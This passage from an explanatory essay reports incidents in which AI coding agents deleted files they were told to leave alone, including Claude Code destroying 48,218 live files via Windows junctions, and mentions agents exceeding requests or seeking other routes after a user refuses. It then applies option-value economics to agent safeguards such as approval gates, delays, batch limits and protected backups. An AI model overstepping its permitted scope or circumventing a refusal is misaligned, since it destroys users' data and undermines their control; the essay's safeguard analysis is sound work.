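In the third case, the agent did the damage while cleaning up. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair some software using copies of his files and to leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another location. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the agent followed these into the developer's live files while clearing out the old environment. It deleted 48,218 files it was not supposed to delete, along with about 7,300 that it was.

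This took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which relied on a Reddit post that the developer later deleted. The agent also damaged the project's Git repository. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and notes that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup. The earlier state could not be restored, at least from what was left on the computer.

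In November 2026, law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that he recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

### The value of waiting

When the agent deleted PocketOS's data, Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used a different route, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

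The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) explains why such a delay is valuable, using choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. If the owner develops it now, she can't get the wilderness back when she later learns how much it was worth. If she waits, she can still develop it. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision its quasi-option value. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

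Suppose an agent can delete an old archive to save 30 euros a year in storage. There is a 20 per cent chance that the company will need the archive in the second year, in which case it would be worth 200 euros. By the end of the first year, the company will know whether it will need the archive.

| Choice | Storage saved, in euros | Expected loss from missing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 60 | 40 | 20 |
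| Keep for both years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep for one year, then decide | 24 | 0 | 24 |

It is better to wait a year and then delete the archive only if nobody needs it. That happens 80 per cent of the time and saves 30 euros, so waiting is worth 24 euros on average. A manager who compares only the first two choices will delete the archive now, which is worth 20 euros. The chance to learn raises the value of keeping the archive for the first year from 0 to 24 euros, so its quasi-option value is 24 euros. But it raises the value of the best decision by only 4 euros, from 20 to 24. *Information and the concept of option value* distinguishes these two quantities.

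Waiting isn't always best. Let $s$ be the yearly saving, $\pi$ the probability that the company needs the archive and $V$ what it would then be worth. If $V$ is greater than $s$, waiting is better than deleting now when

$$\pi V > (1+\pi)\,s.$$

In the example, this is 40 against 36. If the probability were only 10 per cent, it would be 20 against 33, and the company should delete the archive now.

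### Choosing safeguards for an agent

Several developers already sort actions by whether the agent can undo them. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for working alongside agents, the developer marks each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always needs approval to upload a file but never to scroll. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also considers how much damage a mistake would do. It describes a gate that blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person.

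The choice also depends on whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. Suppose an agent edits a formula in a payroll spreadsheet. The edit is easy to reverse, but if it has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, only half of such errors are noticed in time, and an unnoticed one costs 1,000 euros, the expected loss is at least 5 euros. A thank-you email can't be unsent, but if a bad one is equally likely and costs 20 euros, the expected loss is 0.20 euros. A system that asks for approval only before irreversible actions would check the email and let the payroll edit through, even though the edit has the higher expected loss.

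The choice also depends on who would be affected. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who relies on an automated check for all his own coding but reviews Claude's comments himself when they concern other teams' work. His own files are easy to restore, but he can't control what colleagues do after reading a comment.

A person can also approve a whole class of actions at once. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets users set limits such as "only send emails to addresses at this company". Users granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. But limiting where an agent may act doesn't ensure that it does only what the user wanted. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than asked. Agents may also look for another way to proceed when a user refuses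 a request, so blocking one action doesn't always prevent the harm.

Saving the state beforehand makes repair possible, but only if the copy survives the mistake. Baude's copy survived, but PocketOS's own backups did not. A company should therefore keep at least one copy that the agent has no permission to delete, and practise restoring it before anything goes wrong, which would have shown Lemkin that his rollback worked.

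Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it before it takes effect. PocketOS contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have been enough. Delays also work for emails and payments that can wait. But someone has to find out about the pending action, and the agent must not be able to bypass the delay.

A limit on batch size restricts how much an agent can do before someone looks at the result. The developer's test environment contained about 7,300 files to delete. If the agent had been forced to stop after 8,000 deletions, more than 40,000 of the live files would have survived. Even a generous limit can help, as long as someone knows roughly how big the job should be.

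An agent should take irreversible steps, such as buying a non-refundable plane ticket, as late as possible. For instance, before sending 5,000 customers a new price list, it can prepare the messages, check the prices and send a copy to a colleague.

Staged release applies the same caution to the agent itself. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its new agent has a fault that affects all of them. If the company gives everyone the agent at once, the expected number of affected customers is 1,000. If it starts with 1,000 customers and has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the fault before giving the agent to the rest, the expected number falls to 109. This helps only with faults that show up during the trial, so a trial in March won't reveal a mistake that the agent makes only when it closes the year's accounts in December.

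### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty model from all its users. Once it publishes them, it can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Noticing a problem after publication therefore helps much less than usual, so the decision to publish is close to the case in the last row of the first table, where nothing can be repaired and checks beforehand are worth the most.

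Waiting also has option value, because a developer that withholds a model's weights today can still publish them next year. Meanwhile, it can offer the model through its own servers and see how people misuse it. This won't show what people could do with the weights themselves, such as retraining the model to remove its safeguards, so the developer should try that itself before publishing them.

The delay holds back researchers who want to study the model and companies that can't send their data to someone else's servers. The developer gains little by waiting if a model with the same abilities is already public, because people who want to misuse the model can use that one instead.
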